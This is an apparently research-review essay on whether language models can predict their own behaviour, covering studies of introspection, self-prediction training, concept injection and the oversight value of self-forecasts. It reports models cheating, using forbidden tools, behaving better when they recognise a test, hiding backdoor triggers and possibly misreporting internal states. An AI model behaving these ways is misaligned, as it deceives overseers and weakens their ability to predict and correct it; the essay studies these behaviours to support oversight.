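A more flattering forecast can be more accurate. For cheating, the models' forecasts about themselves were almost right on average, while their forecasts about AI agents were 31 points too high. For forbidden tools, both were far too low. Across all nine behaviours, forecasts from a description missed the measured rate by an average of 25 points when they were about "you" and 27 when they were about AI agents. Asking about AI agents reduces the overall bias mainly because the overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so an overseer shouldn't expect it to make any single answer more accurate.

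More precise questions could make the bias worse. When Blandfort and Pawar told models exactly what would count as cheating, without showing them the test items, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast for itself fell from 75% to 0%. Five of the six smaller models still answered 0% for every condition even when given a full description of the forbidden-tool test.

The models might have been withholding information. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a survey technique for embarrassing questions, in which the model reports only how many behaviours on a list it would engage in. By comparing answers to lists with and without the behaviour of interest, researchers can estimate its rate without asking for an admission. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.00 with behaviour on the practice conditions. Slang and an assurance that "models do this all the time" produced useful answers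 about forbidden tools from one model, but not from the others. These results are evidence against the idea that models have accurate information about their own behaviour that they would share if they could do so safely, although a model could also misreport the number of behaviours.

### Is the cross-model mean a fair life table?

In one way, the cross-model mean is a much tougher comparison than a life table, because it uses other models' behaviour on the same tests. It is as if an actuary forecasting a customer's next twenty years had already watched eleven similar people live through them. Blandfort and Pawar use the mean to separate what models have in common from what is specific to each one, not as a standard that self-predictions must beat.

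The mean also looks better calibrated than it would be for a new model. Its average bias was only −1 percentage point, largely because of how it is calculated. If one model misbehaves less than the others, their average will be too high for it, and its low rate will make the average too low for them. These errors nearly cancel out over the whole pool. They need not cancel out for a model from outside the pool, and an unusually safe or dangerous one could be far from the average.

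The results also depend on which models are in this small pool, and the three larger models count twice in the averages for the smaller ones. Adding close relatives of a model, such as its previous version, would probably improve the cross-model mean and shrink the model-specific share. Using a pool of very different models would have the opposite effect.

General ability is a poor substitute for data on how comparable models behave. *PropensityBench* (2025), the source of the forbidden-tool test, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general quality and their safety in that test. Knowing that a new model is about as capable as an existing one therefore gives little reason to expect it to behave similarly.

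There is even less evidence on the most capable models. Because several of them never misbehaved in the agent tasks, Blandfort and Pawar compared the larger and smaller models only on demographic bias, exam accuracy, sycophancy and cheating. Item-informed self-predictions averaged +0.36 for the larger models and +0.32 for the smaller ones. For forecasts from a description, the larger models' advantage was +0.02, but the 95% interval reached +0.17, so a useful improvement remains possible. The study did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

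All nine tests are public or use public questions, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. Blandfort and Pawar argue that this should make self-prediction easier, which strengthens their negative result. But models that recognise a test may behave unusually well in it, which would distort both the measured outcomes and the cross-model mean.

An overseer has a cross-model mean only if researchers have already tested other models in the same situation. They can compare a newly released model with existing ones on established tests. If the situation is new, nobody has measured any model in it, and testing other models would require the same staging that makes the first hard to test. The only outside forecasts then come from people or models reading about the situation. In that case, the closest counterpart to a life table is the generic-agent question, which gave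 a correlation of +0.16 from a description, compared with +0.04 for asking the model about itself.

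## Does a model have special access to its own behaviour?

A self-prediction can improve an outsider's forecast simply because the outsider knows little. That is why, in Bhattacharyya and colleagues' study, models' confidence ratings lost most of their value once the outsider had a good measure of each task's difficulty.

Privileged access is the stronger claim that a model can use information about itself that an equally informed outsider can't. The smoker with an unrecorded heart murmur could improve an actuary's forecast, but so could his doctor. His knowledge of a chest pain he hasn't mentioned to anyone would be more like privileged access. To test a model for privileged access, researchers have to give an outsider the same facts and make sure the outsider is equally good at using them.

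In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) describe a patient who wakes up, looks at a thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The report is about the patient's own body, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer. They propose that a model introspects only if its method of learning about itself is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

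They applied this standard by having four models from OpenAI and Google each write a sentence and then classify their own temperature setting as high or low. The answer was nearly always "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. These answers were no more accurate than guessing, or than those of another model given the same sentence.

Even a label computed from a model's internal numbers may be easy to guess without seeing those numbers. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined a study in which models learned from examples to predict such labels for sentences about everyday actions. For one kind of label, a simple classifier that saw only the input words did at least as well as the model. When Singh and colleagues redefined another kind so that it no longer reflected whether the action was ethical, the model's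 accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common answer.

### Two models trained on the same facts

Binder and colleagues introduced the test that most later researchers use. They first trained a model, such as Llama 3.1 70B, on 30,000 questions about its own replies, with the correct answers. They then trained a second model, such as GPT-4o, on the same number and mix of questions about the trained Llama's replies. Finally, they had both models predict Llama's replies to prompts from six datasets that neither had seen in training.

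The questions were about properties of a model's reply, such as its second character or whether the model chose the option that made more money. Neither model could write out reasoning before answering. If both relied only on the training examples, Llama should have had no consistent advantage in predicting itself.

| Forecaster | Accuracy in predicting Llama | Accuracy in predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
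| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

It is important that the advantage appears in both directions. If GPT-4o were simply a better forecaster, it would have done better in both columns. If Llama were simply easier to predict, both forecasters would have done better in the first column. We can remove both effects by averaging the two differences:

self-advantage = ½ [(48.5 − 31.8) + (49.4 − 36.6)] ≈ 15 percentage points.

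The advantage was much smaller for GPT-3.5, at 0.8 points. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 training examples, at around 35%.

The trained models also got better at estimating the probabilities of their possible answers, although their training examples contained only the most likely answer and no probabilities. For example, if a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a perfect forecast would give "a" a 70% chance of being the second character. On one set of questions about animals, training Llama on its own replies reduced the average error in its probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while the rival's error was 21.3. The improvement was smaller for other properties of Llama's replies.

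Binder and colleagues then took a GPT-4o model that had already learned to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 replies by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new training included no prediction tasks. On new prompts where it had changed the model's replies, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. If GPT-4o had only memorised facts about itself, its predictions should have kept matching its old behaviour.

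The size of this effect depended on the question. For a yes-or-no question about the ethical stance of a reply, 76.0% of predictions matched the new behaviour and 24.0% matched the old. These figures must add up to 100% because the old and new answers were the only two options. For the third character of a reply, 24.9% of predictions matched the new behaviour and 18.3% matched the old.

The method failed on long responses. The models couldn't predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or recognise a bias towards particular opinions in their own answers. Training them to predict their replies didn't consistently improve their performance on other tests of self-knowledge, or help copies of the same model coordinate. Without this training, only GPT-4o did better than always guessing the most common answer, by a small margin, so the test doesn't show that a model without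 it can use privileged access when asked for a forecast.

### Predicting a reply by producing it

A commenter on Binder, Chua and colleagues' post *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* suggested that training had only taught the models to ignore the hypothetical. Asked "If someone asked you for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, what would be the second letter of your response?", a model might just generate the next country, "Togo", and give its second letter, "o", without reasoning about itself. A rival model would do the same but generate a different country.

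Binder and colleagues accept that a model may be doing something like self-simulation, in which it internally works out its reply and then a property of that reply. They argue that this can still provide facts about the model. For example, the question of whether a company should charge for software updates has no correct answer, so working out what the model would say provides information about its preferences.

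For forecasting, the mechanism matters more than whether we call it introspection, because it would explain where the method works. A model may be able to work out one word internally before it answers, but not a whole story, let alone forty steps of a task in which a user and several programs also respond. Self-simulation would therefore work best on short replies, which an overseer could get just by sending the prompt. Applied strictly, the computation standard proposed by Song, Lederman and colleagues would exclude self-simulation for that reason, although they cite Binder and colleagues' results as evidence of privileged access.

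### When the rival is nearly the same model

Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and learned from different data. A model is more similar to itself than to another model, so it could predict itself better even without special access. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raised this objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* and tested it on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters.

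Researchers measured each model's preferences in two ways. They measured them directly by comparing the probabilities the model gave to two sentences, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and they also asked the model which sentence was better English. If model A has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match model B's, even when A and B are very similar.

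To separate the two explanations, they estimated a formula of roughly this kind for every pair of models:

agreement = *a* + *b* × similarity + *c* × (1 if A and B are the same model, 0 otherwise).

Agreement is the correlation between A's answers and B's probabilities, and similarity is the correlation between the two models' probabilities. Privileged access would make *c* positive.

The researchers started with 1,048 sentence pairs and kept the 294 on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. Similar models predicted each other better, with *b* at 0.10. But once the formula allowed for similarity, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than other models' probabilities. This adjusted agreement was 0.05 higher for two different models, whether from the same family or unrelated, than for a model paired with itself. With those figures, A's answers would match an unrelated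 model's probabilities as well as A's own if the two models' probabilities had a correlation of 0.5.

That doesn't mean models are worse at predicting themselves. A model's similarity to itself is always exactly 1, so the formula has to extend a trend based mostly on dissimilar models. The cleanest comparison is between copies of one model trained from different random starting points, which are almost identical. A model agreed with such a copy about as much as it agreed with itself, but only the OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, had these copies. There was also no evidence of special access among the larger models alone, or in a second experiment with four sets of 1,000 questions about which word should come next.

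Even within one model, the correlation between answers about grammar and the model's own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, which leaves little room for any self-advantage to appear. The questions may partly explain the weak correlation. "Which is the better English sentence?" is about English, and a model could answer it correctly while its own probabilities favoured the other sentence. The models were not forecasting their own behaviour, and Song, Mahowald and Hu didn't give them the training in self-prediction that Binder and colleagues had used.

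Their findings therefore don't refute the 15-point advantage, but they show that the evidence for it lacks a comparison with a rival model that differs from Llama only in its random starting point. Such a rival might have predicted Llama's replies nearly as well as Llama did. Blandfort and Pawar, who tested models without training them first and on behaviours closer to those an overseer cares about, found a self-advantage of only +0.02 in correlation.

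### Repeating the test on prompt changes

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies Binder and colleagues' test to the more practical question of whether a given edit to a prompt would change what a model does. Zeng and colleagues' benchmark includes similar questions, but Karvonen and colleagues looked for edits that explain surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations.

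In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short function that picks a random number, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", although the code didn't use them that way. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 replies. An outsider could guess from the code that the names caused the error, but might not know how strongly they would mislead this particular model.

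Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the results of such experiments. One version of each model was trained on data about itself, and another on data about the other model. After this training, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and only read the conversation, did about as well as the models trained to predict themselves. The AUCs were within 0.03 of each other on every set of held-out edits.

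These models are small, and Binder and colleagues also found almost no advantage for GPT-3.5, so larger models might have done better. The forecasters also had access to the original conversation, including the target model's reply, which may have given the rival most of the information it needed.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Qwen2.5 72B predicted Llama 3 70B's errors better than Llama did. Qwen was also better than Llama at predicting Qwen's errors, so its greater general skill could hide a small advantage for Llama in predicting itself. Checking for a self-advantage requires averaging how much better or worse each model predicted its own errors than the other model did, as in the calculation for Llama and GPT-4o.

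### Evidence for privileged access in newer models

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report privileged access in newer models without any special training. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks:

- predicting a particular word of a reply, such as the third;
- predicting which option the model would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step;
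- identifying which of several similar prompts led to a given reply;
- guessing a secret word from clues that the model wrote in another conversation.

The prompts were open-ended and chosen because different models reply to them differently, which makes general knowledge less useful for predicting a reply. Across the tasks and models, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

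The other models had no training on the target's behaviour and no record of it, so they could predict only from the prompt and their own tendencies. The test therefore shows that models differ, but not that a well-informed outsider would predict worse than the target. Naphade and colleagues also didn't control for similarity, and they compared each model with the average of the others, whereas an overseer would choose the best predictor.

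The advantage seems small and uneven. The "Self Introspection" row in the results table appears to give the average score of models predicting themselves. If so, self-prediction scored 64.2% overall, compared with an average of 63.4% for the ten models listed. It was ahead by 6 points on ethical dilemmas and 2 on predicting words, but behind by 4 on identifying prompts and 1 on the clues. Five of the ten models scored higher overall than self-prediction did.

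The researchers asked GPT-5.2 for immediate answers to the ethical dilemmas. They separately asked it to predict, also without reasoning, what it would conclude after careful thought. The predictions were much closer to its actual conclusions than the immediate answers were.

The researchers looked for the mechanism in Qwen3 32B. When a model computes its next token, it gives different amounts of weight, called attention, to the tokens before it. In one layer near the end of the network, asking for a prediction spread attention more evenly over the text of the dilemma, a mechanism the researchers call attention diffusion. When they copied that attention pattern into a run that asked for an immediate answer, it reproduced 23.9% of the shift in the model's preference between the two options.

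This shows that one part of the computation helps to change the answer, but not that the model is using knowledge of itself. Naphade and colleagues suggest that spreading attention leads to a broader and more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, that analysis alone may bring the model's answer closer to the one it reaches after reasoning. They could check this by asking the model what any careful AI assistant would conclude. If that request spread attention equally and gave equally good predictions, the mechanism would not depend on the model's knowledge of itself.

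In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3 8B to begin its replies to 500 prompts with words drawn at random from a list of 50. They then asked it what its first or second word would be, a question it had never seen in training. It became better at naming the right words, which it couldn't have worked out from general knowledge about AI models. But an outsider with the list of training examples could also have named them, and the researchers didn't test one.

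*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* provides the strongest recent evidence for special access. Models' own explanations removed 11% to 37% of the predictors' errors, and explanations from outside models helped less, even when those models were stronger. The paper attributes the difference to self-knowledge, but the outside models came from other families, so the similarity objection also applies here. Between 5% and 15% of the models' own explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

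### Noticing an internal state

Binder and colleagues infer special access from a model's forecasts of its own behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests for it directly by changing a model's internal state and checking whether the model detects the change.

To do this, he recorded the numbers inside a Claude model when it read a request about a particular word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the difference, a pattern that represents the concept, to the model's internal numbers while asking whether it detected an injected thought. He counted a success only if the model reported the injection before the word appeared in its reply and then named the concept, so that it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text.

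Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time with the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. An outsider reading the conversation could not know which concept Lindsey had injected, because nothing in the text reveals it. Naming the concept correctly is therefore much better evidence of access to something internal than a correct forecast, which may have come from general knowledge.

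It is less clear what the models detect. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without altering its internal numbers. Four open models often reported these as injections, even after the researchers had explained the difference. The models may have detected that something was unusual without being able to tell whether someone had altered their internal state. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect an injection without being able to identify the concept. Outside researchers can't alter Claude Opus 4.1's internal numbers, so neither criticism settles what happens in that model.

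Even perfect detection of its current internal states wouldn't make a model good at forecasting its behaviour. An injected concept is present when the model answers the question, but the state that will lead an agent to delete a file in the fortieth step of a task doesn't exist yet when someone asks about it. Similarly, a man may know exactly how hungry he is now but not know whether he will keep to a diet over Christmas. To forecast that, he needs to know how he behaves in many situations other than his current one.

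Lindsey makes a similar distinction. He would keep the word "introspection" for access to current internal states, and describes what Binder and colleagues study as self-modelling or self-simulation. A model could have either ability without the other. For example, a model that had learned from thousands of records how often it gives in to objections could forecast this accurately without access to its current internal states.

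A model's awareness of its current state could help it predict its behaviour when that state already determines what it will do next. In another experiment, Lindsey put a random word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's internal numbers at a point before the reply, Claude more often accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended partly on what it had been about to say. If an agent has already settled on a plan, similar access might help it report the plan before acting. But that report would predict only the next few steps in one situation, not how often the agent would make such plans in others.

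### Access or accuracy

An overseer who needs to know how a model will behave can use an accurate forecast from any source. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, other models' exam results predicted a model's own results very well. Llama predicted its own behaviour clearly better than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, but it was still wrong more than half the time. The forecast based on other models' results would be far more useful, even though it involves no privileged access.

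An outsider's forecast has other advantages when it is as accurate as the model's own. The outsider has no obvious reason to describe the model favourably, and the overseer can replace it when a better one becomes available. The overseer can also give several outsiders the same records and compare their forecasts. If a forecast depends on information that only the model has, nobody can check it before the event. Lindsey warns that a model with real access to its own states might learn to misreport them.

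Privileged access would matter most when outside predictors have little evidence. A newly trained model may have no track record, and if it is unusual, other models' behaviour will be a poor guide to its own. Ashuach and colleagues found some privileged information in the internal activations of models answering factual questions. From the early or middle layers onwards, a model's own activations became more useful than another model's for predicting its behaviour. This would make sense if the activations partly reflected whether the model had found the fact in its memory, since two otherwise similar models could easily differ in which facts they remember.

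But it takes little effort to ask a model a factual question and check its answer. The case for relying on a model's predictions of its own behaviour is strongest for long tasks in new settings, where none of these studies has found privileged access.

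## When training changes the behaviour being predicted

People in the Health and Retirement Study rightly lowered their stated chance of reaching 75 after a cancer diagnosis. The closest equivalent for a model is further training, which can change its behaviour abruptly. Developers update their models often, so self-predictions that don't follow such changes will soon be wrong. Binder and colleagues found that GPT-4o's predictions partly followed a change in its behaviour, but they had already trained it to predict its own behaviour. It would be more useful to know whether a model without that training also changes its self-predictions.

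### Habits that nobody described to the model

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained chat models such as GPT-4o on examples of a habit without describing it. In one experiment, the examples were multiple-choice questions about economic decisions in which the answer was always the riskier option and the word "risk" never appeared. In another, the model played a long conversational game, trying to make the user say a particular word. In a third, it wrote code with security flaws.

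The researchers then asked the models about themselves in new conversations without examples of the habit. Models trained on risky choices called themselves "bold", "aggressive" and "reckless", and a model trained on flawed code described its own code as insecure. The self-descriptions shifted towards the trained behaviour for all three habits, although on some questions the answers were noisy and only slightly better than the baseline.

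Betley and colleagues also trained a model to take different risks depending on whether it was acting as itself or as a character such as "my friend Lucy" or a family doctor. The model described each one's attitude to risk without mixing them up, so the training hadn't simply made it use words like "bold" about everyone.

These descriptions give the direction of a habit but not its frequency. A model that takes the riskier option every time and one that takes it 60% of the time could both call themselves risk-seeking. In a more exact test described by Lindsey, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for the features of each option. The models could then report the weights without seeing any of their own choices, and further training made the reports more accurate.

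The results were weaker for backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger. In multiple-choice questions, models had some ability to report whether they had a backdoor. They could also pick out the trigger when the question described the behaviour it caused. But when Betley and colleagues asked an open question, such as what prompt would make them write malicious code, the models couldn't name the trigger.

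The researchers suspect that the models couldn't name their backdoor triggers because of the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned to go from A to B can't go from B to A. The models could name their triggers once the training data included some examples in reverse order. An overseer looking for an unknown backdoor couldn't add those examples, or write a multiple-choice question that included the right trigger.

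### Playing a character

Sceptics argue that training a model on risky choices may make it play a bold character and so describe itself as bold. The model has learned from text by and about people which traits go together. Similarly, an actor who has rehearsed only a gambler's scenes could answer questions as the gambler, including questions the script never covers.

This may not matter for forecasting, because the same character also makes the choices. But if the explanation is right, self-descriptions should reflect training that produces a familiar type of person and miss habits that fit no type. They might also include traits the model doesn't have. For example, a model trained to gamble with money might say it would take risks with a patient's treatment when it wouldn't.

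The evidence is mixed. Few texts contain anything like the word game, though a character who steers a conversation isn't unusual. Plunkett and colleagues' random weights match no familiar character, so they are harder to explain this way. But the models were worst at describing backdoors, which are the strangest of the habits.

Experiments inside the models show that the habit and the description are closely connected. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a rank-1 adapter, the smallest version of a common add-on to a model's weights, is enough to produce the self-description. Adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal numbers reproduces the full effect on behaviour. Each pattern is specific to one kind of behaviour, so there seems to be no general mechanism for self-description. A single pattern could represent a bold character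 as easily as a fact about the model.

Lindsey argues that the models must be using privileged access to their own internals. But anyone who had read the training examples could also have predicted that the models would take risks. The self-descriptions would be most valuable when nobody has noticed what the training data teaches.

### Rewarding accurate self-predictions

Developers could also train models to predict themselves. Zeng and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, using about 100 public datasets outside their nine-question benchmark. They had Claude Opus 4.5 suggest edits to prompts, then had the model in training answer both versions several times to see whether each edit changed its answer. The model earned up to one point for an accurate prediction and half a point for using the required format.

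The table shows average skill on the benchmark before and after training on all the question types. The last two columns, calculated from the results for each question, leave out the two questions that ask the model to write text, because these inflate the average.

| Model | All nine questions, before | All nine, after | Other seven, before | Other seven, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.007 | +0.092 | −0.104 | 0.000 |
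| Qwen3 8B | +0.108 | +0.120 | −0.013 | −0.002 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.080 | +0.127 | −0.027 | −0.001 |

All three models improved, but on the seven questions their predictions ended up no better, on average, than a rule based only on their usual behaviour. Llama started well below that rule and caught up with it. All three still scored slightly below zero when predicting whether an edit would change their answer, but they did better than the rule at choosing which of three edits was most likely to change it.

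Some of the improvement came from the models learning to give a usable answer. Before training, gpt-oss-20b often used up its token allowance while reasoning and never replied, which scored zero. Zeng and colleagues estimate that better predictions account for 38% of the rise in gpt-oss-20b's raw score, 45% of the rise in Llama's and 88% of the rise in Qwen's, and that the rest came from more answers in the right format.

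Training on one type of question didn't always help with others. When Llama trained only on predicting whether its answers would be correct, its average skill rose from −0.007 to +0.030, but it got worse at predicting whether an edit would change its answer. In another set of training questions, closer to the actions that concern overseers, the model had to predict how a judge would score its conduct in a long conversation after a change to an earlier turn. Training on these questions raised average skill on the benchmark for Llama and gpt-oss-20b but lowered it for Qwen.

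Training with rewards worked better than training by imitation. When Llama learned to copy correct answers to one type of question, its average skill fell to −0.069 because it began to produce gibberish on the other types.

Training didn't give models a consistent advantage in predicting themselves. After training on how likely an edit was to change an answer, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. But Qwen and gpt-oss-20b each predicted themselves better than the other predicted them. Skill was 0.129 against 0.067 for Qwen's behaviour and 0.125 against 0.085 for gpt-oss-20b's, an average self-advantage of 0.05. Zeng and colleagues conclude that general ability matters at least as much as whose behaviour is being predicted.

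### Learning from an outdated record

Training a model to predict its behaviour can also change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar studied this change in four models, using 151 categories of questions about a model's behaviour and views. For some questions "yes" affirms the behaviour, and for others "no" does. They measured how much more often a model affirmed a behaviour when the affirming answer was "yes". This tendency to say yes differs greatly between models, so general knowledge about AI is little help in predicting it.

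The researchers trained each model on its own records. In each example, the model saw several questions and had to predict how many out of 100 like them it would answer with "yes". The correct reply was the rate measured before training. The researchers then tested the models on 40 new categories and measured the models' behaviour again.

| Model | Correlation with own behaviour, before training | With new behaviour, after training | With old behaviour, after training | Average change in behaviour |
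|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 27 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 4 points |

Every model became better at predicting itself. But Qwen's predictions fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour, so they partly described how it used to behave. Llama's behaviour changed most, and its predictions fitted its new behaviour better, although Blandfort and Pawar say the predictions partly described its old behaviour. The correlations don't measure the level of the predictions, so a rise of 27 points in every category would not change them.

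Training can also improve predictions by making the model easier to predict. On the demographic bias test, the correlation between self-predictions and behaviour rose for all four models, by 0.04 to 0.41. For three of them, the cross-model mean also became more accurate, because training had made their behaviour more typical. Subtracting the change in the mean's accuracy leaves gains of 0.07 to 0.29. Predictions of exam accuracy and sycophancy showed no consistent gain.

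Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder and colleagues' method of training models to predict properties of their single replies. Llama's accuracy on new prompts rose from 46% to 74%, but the average correlation between its self-predictions and its rates of behaviour across situations barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. The other three models showed much the same pattern. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model already computes something about its next reply when it reads a prompt, so training only has to connect that information to the answer. A rate across many situations isn't present in any one computation, so the model can only memorise it. They haven't tested this explanation.

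### The fixed-point problem

Suppose a model gives in to 40% of objections. Researchers train it to predict a rate of 40%, but the training also makes it firmer, and they then measure a rate of 30%. They go back to the original model and train it to predict 30% instead. In this example, training the original model to predict a rate of *x* always produces an actual rate of 10% + *x*/2.

| Round | Rate the model learns to state | Rate measured afterwards | Error |
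|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| 2 | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| 3 | 25% | 22.5% | 2.5 points |
| 4 | 22.5% | 21.25% | 1.25 points |

The error halves in each round, and both rates approach 20%. That is the fixed point, because a model trained to say "20%" does give in to 20% of objections. Here the training changes the outcome even if nobody asks for the forecast, whereas in Oesterheld and colleagues' example of the bank run, a forecast changed the outcome because people read it.

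Repeating the process doesn't always make the prediction more accurate. If the actual rate were 80% − 1.5*x*, a model trained to say "40%" would give in to 20% of objections, one trained to say "20%" would give in to 50%, and one trained to say "50%" would give in to 5%. The errors grow from 20 points to 30 and then 45. The stated and actual rates match at a fixed point of 32%, but each round moves further from it. Near a fixed point, the errors shrink only if changing the stated rate by one point changes the behaviour by less than one point.

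Blandfort and Pawar ran a single round, so nobody knows which pattern real models would follow. Gemma came close to a fixed point immediately because its behaviour hardly changed.

Even when the rounds converge, measurement error limits how closely the forecasts can match the behaviour. With 20 replies per condition, sampling error is typically as large as the whole error in the first round. Reaching a fixed point also doesn't improve the behaviour. If the fixed point had been 60%, the researchers would have made the model more sycophantic to make its forecasts accurate. Each round requires measuring the behaviour again, so the method doesn't help where measurement is too difficult.

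Zeng and colleagues tried a related remedy, updating the correct answers as training changed the model. With reinforcement learning on one type of question, the best AUC was 0.70 without updates and between 0.51 and 0.67 with them. With imitation, updating did not reliably improve results, apparently because the model's replies had barely changed.

A company could avoid the problem by leaving the model's weights unchanged. It could measure the behaviour and correct the forecasts afterwards or, as Blandfort and Pawar suggest, let the model look up its own record when asked for a prediction. The lookup would have to happen in a separate conversation from the task.

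### Predictions that follow the change

A model trained on out-of-date answers about its own behaviour can still make up-to-date predictions. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to predict how its answers would change if part of a prompt, such as a hint about the right answer, were missing. The predictions it was trained to give came from its behaviour before training and stayed fixed throughout. The researchers also penalised the model for departing from its original behaviour, which limited the change in its behaviour but didn't prevent it.

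When the old and new behaviour called for different predictions, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements of people's stories, and 63% for refusals that depended on the user's stated role. Without the penalty, the behaviour changed more, and the predictions matched the old behaviour better than the new.

Guo and colleagues then varied the share of training answers that matched the model's current behaviour. Predictions followed the current behaviour when at least 70% of the answers matched it, but at 60% or less they fitted neither the old behaviour nor the current one. When all the answers came from Llama, Qwen's predictions still fitted Qwen's own behaviour best, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

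The closest parallel to a cancer diagnosis is an experiment in which Guo and colleagues changed the model's behaviour by adding unrelated training, such as warm, empathetic conversations that make models more sycophantic. Although they didn't update the correct predictions, the model's predictions moved towards its new behaviour in all four combinations they tried.

They also tested a rival predictor that started from the same weights as the changed model, which Binder and colleagues had not done. They trained this second copy of Qwen on the changed model's behaviour and on correct predictions about it. The copy predicted the changed model's behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the changed model itself. This is better evidence of privileged access than a comparison between Llama and GPT-4o.

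The method has worked only in narrow conditions. Each model trained on a single type of question and answered new examples of that type. Without the training, Qwen predicted correctly only 14% to 18% of the time. Changing the learning rate, which controls how much each training step alters the model, also produced some results that the 70% threshold doesn't explain.

### How long a validation result lasts

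Researchers can follow the same people for decades, and a study of the forecasts they made in 1992 is still about those people. An updated model may keep its name but behave differently, so it is more like a new respondent than the same one a few years later. A validation result therefore applies only to the model version and settings that were tested.

Changing a model's settings can alter its behaviour and how well it predicts that behaviour, even when its weights stay the same. When Blandfort and Pawar turned on extra reasoning, the average correlation between self-predictions and behaviour fell by 0.16 for Claude Sonnet 5 and rose by 0.10 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. With the extra reasoning, Sonnet 5 also answered a question about forbidden tools that it had previously refused. Companies can also change the system behind a model's name without users noticing, so the researchers record the date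 of each query and the exact version they requested.

A model's behaviour can change while its forecast stays the same. Most of the smaller models in Blandfort and Pawar's study said they would never use forbidden tools, whatever the condition. If an update made such a model use them more often, its forecast would probably still be 0%. A changed forecast still needs checking, but it is more informative, because when Betley and colleagues made large, simple changes to models' behaviour, the models' self-descriptions changed to match.

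After an update, an overseer could repeat only part of the original test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misbehaviour from 10% to 20% in one condition, they would need about 200 replies from each version of the model. Checking 20 conditions would take 4,000 replies from the updated model. That is easy when each reply is a refusal or an answer to a short question, but hardly practical when an agent has to work for several hours to produce each one.

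## Using self-predictions in oversight

Validating a model's forecasts takes a lot of work, so an overseer should first ask what the forecasts would change. A forecast is useful only if it leads the overseer to act differently, for example by reviewing a task they would otherwise have let through. Accuracy scores can't show whether a forecast is useful, because they don't account for the resources a review takes or the harm it prevents.

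### The cost-loss value score

Bago d'Uva and colleagues faced the same problem with survival forecasts and used a method from weather forecasting. They describe a widow who wants to leave the family home to her daughter but will have to sell it to support herself if she lives for a long time. She can avoid this by buying an annuity, which pays an income for life. Suppose the annuity costs *C*, losing the house would cost *L*, and her chance of living that long is *P*. Without the annuity, her expected loss is *PL*, so she should buy the annuity if *P* is at least *C*/*L*.

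The value score compares the average cost per person under three ways of deciding. If people know only the base rate, *π*, they all make the same choice, and the cost is *πL* or *C*, whichever is lower. If they could see the future, only those who were going to live long would buy, at an average cost of *πC*. If they rely on their own forecasts, the average cost is *C* times the share who buy, plus *L* times the share who don't buy but live long. Then

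value = (cost with base rate − cost with forecasts) ÷ (cost with base rate − cost with perfect foresight).

Perfect forecasts have a value of 1, and forecasts that lead to no better decisions than the base rate have a value of 0. A negative value means that people would have done better to ignore the forecasts and use the base rate. Only the ratio of *C* to *L* matters, so doubling both leaves the value unchanged.

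The survival forecasts had a negative value at most cost-loss ratios. When protection cost 9% of the loss, men's forecasts had a value of about −1, so relying on them raised the expected cost by as much as perfect foresight would have lowered it. Women's forecasts had the same value when protection cost 16% of the loss. Much of the added cost came from people who gave themselves no chance of reaching 75. They would have turned down even a very cheap annuity, yet almost half of the men and about 60% of the women who gave that answer lived to 75.

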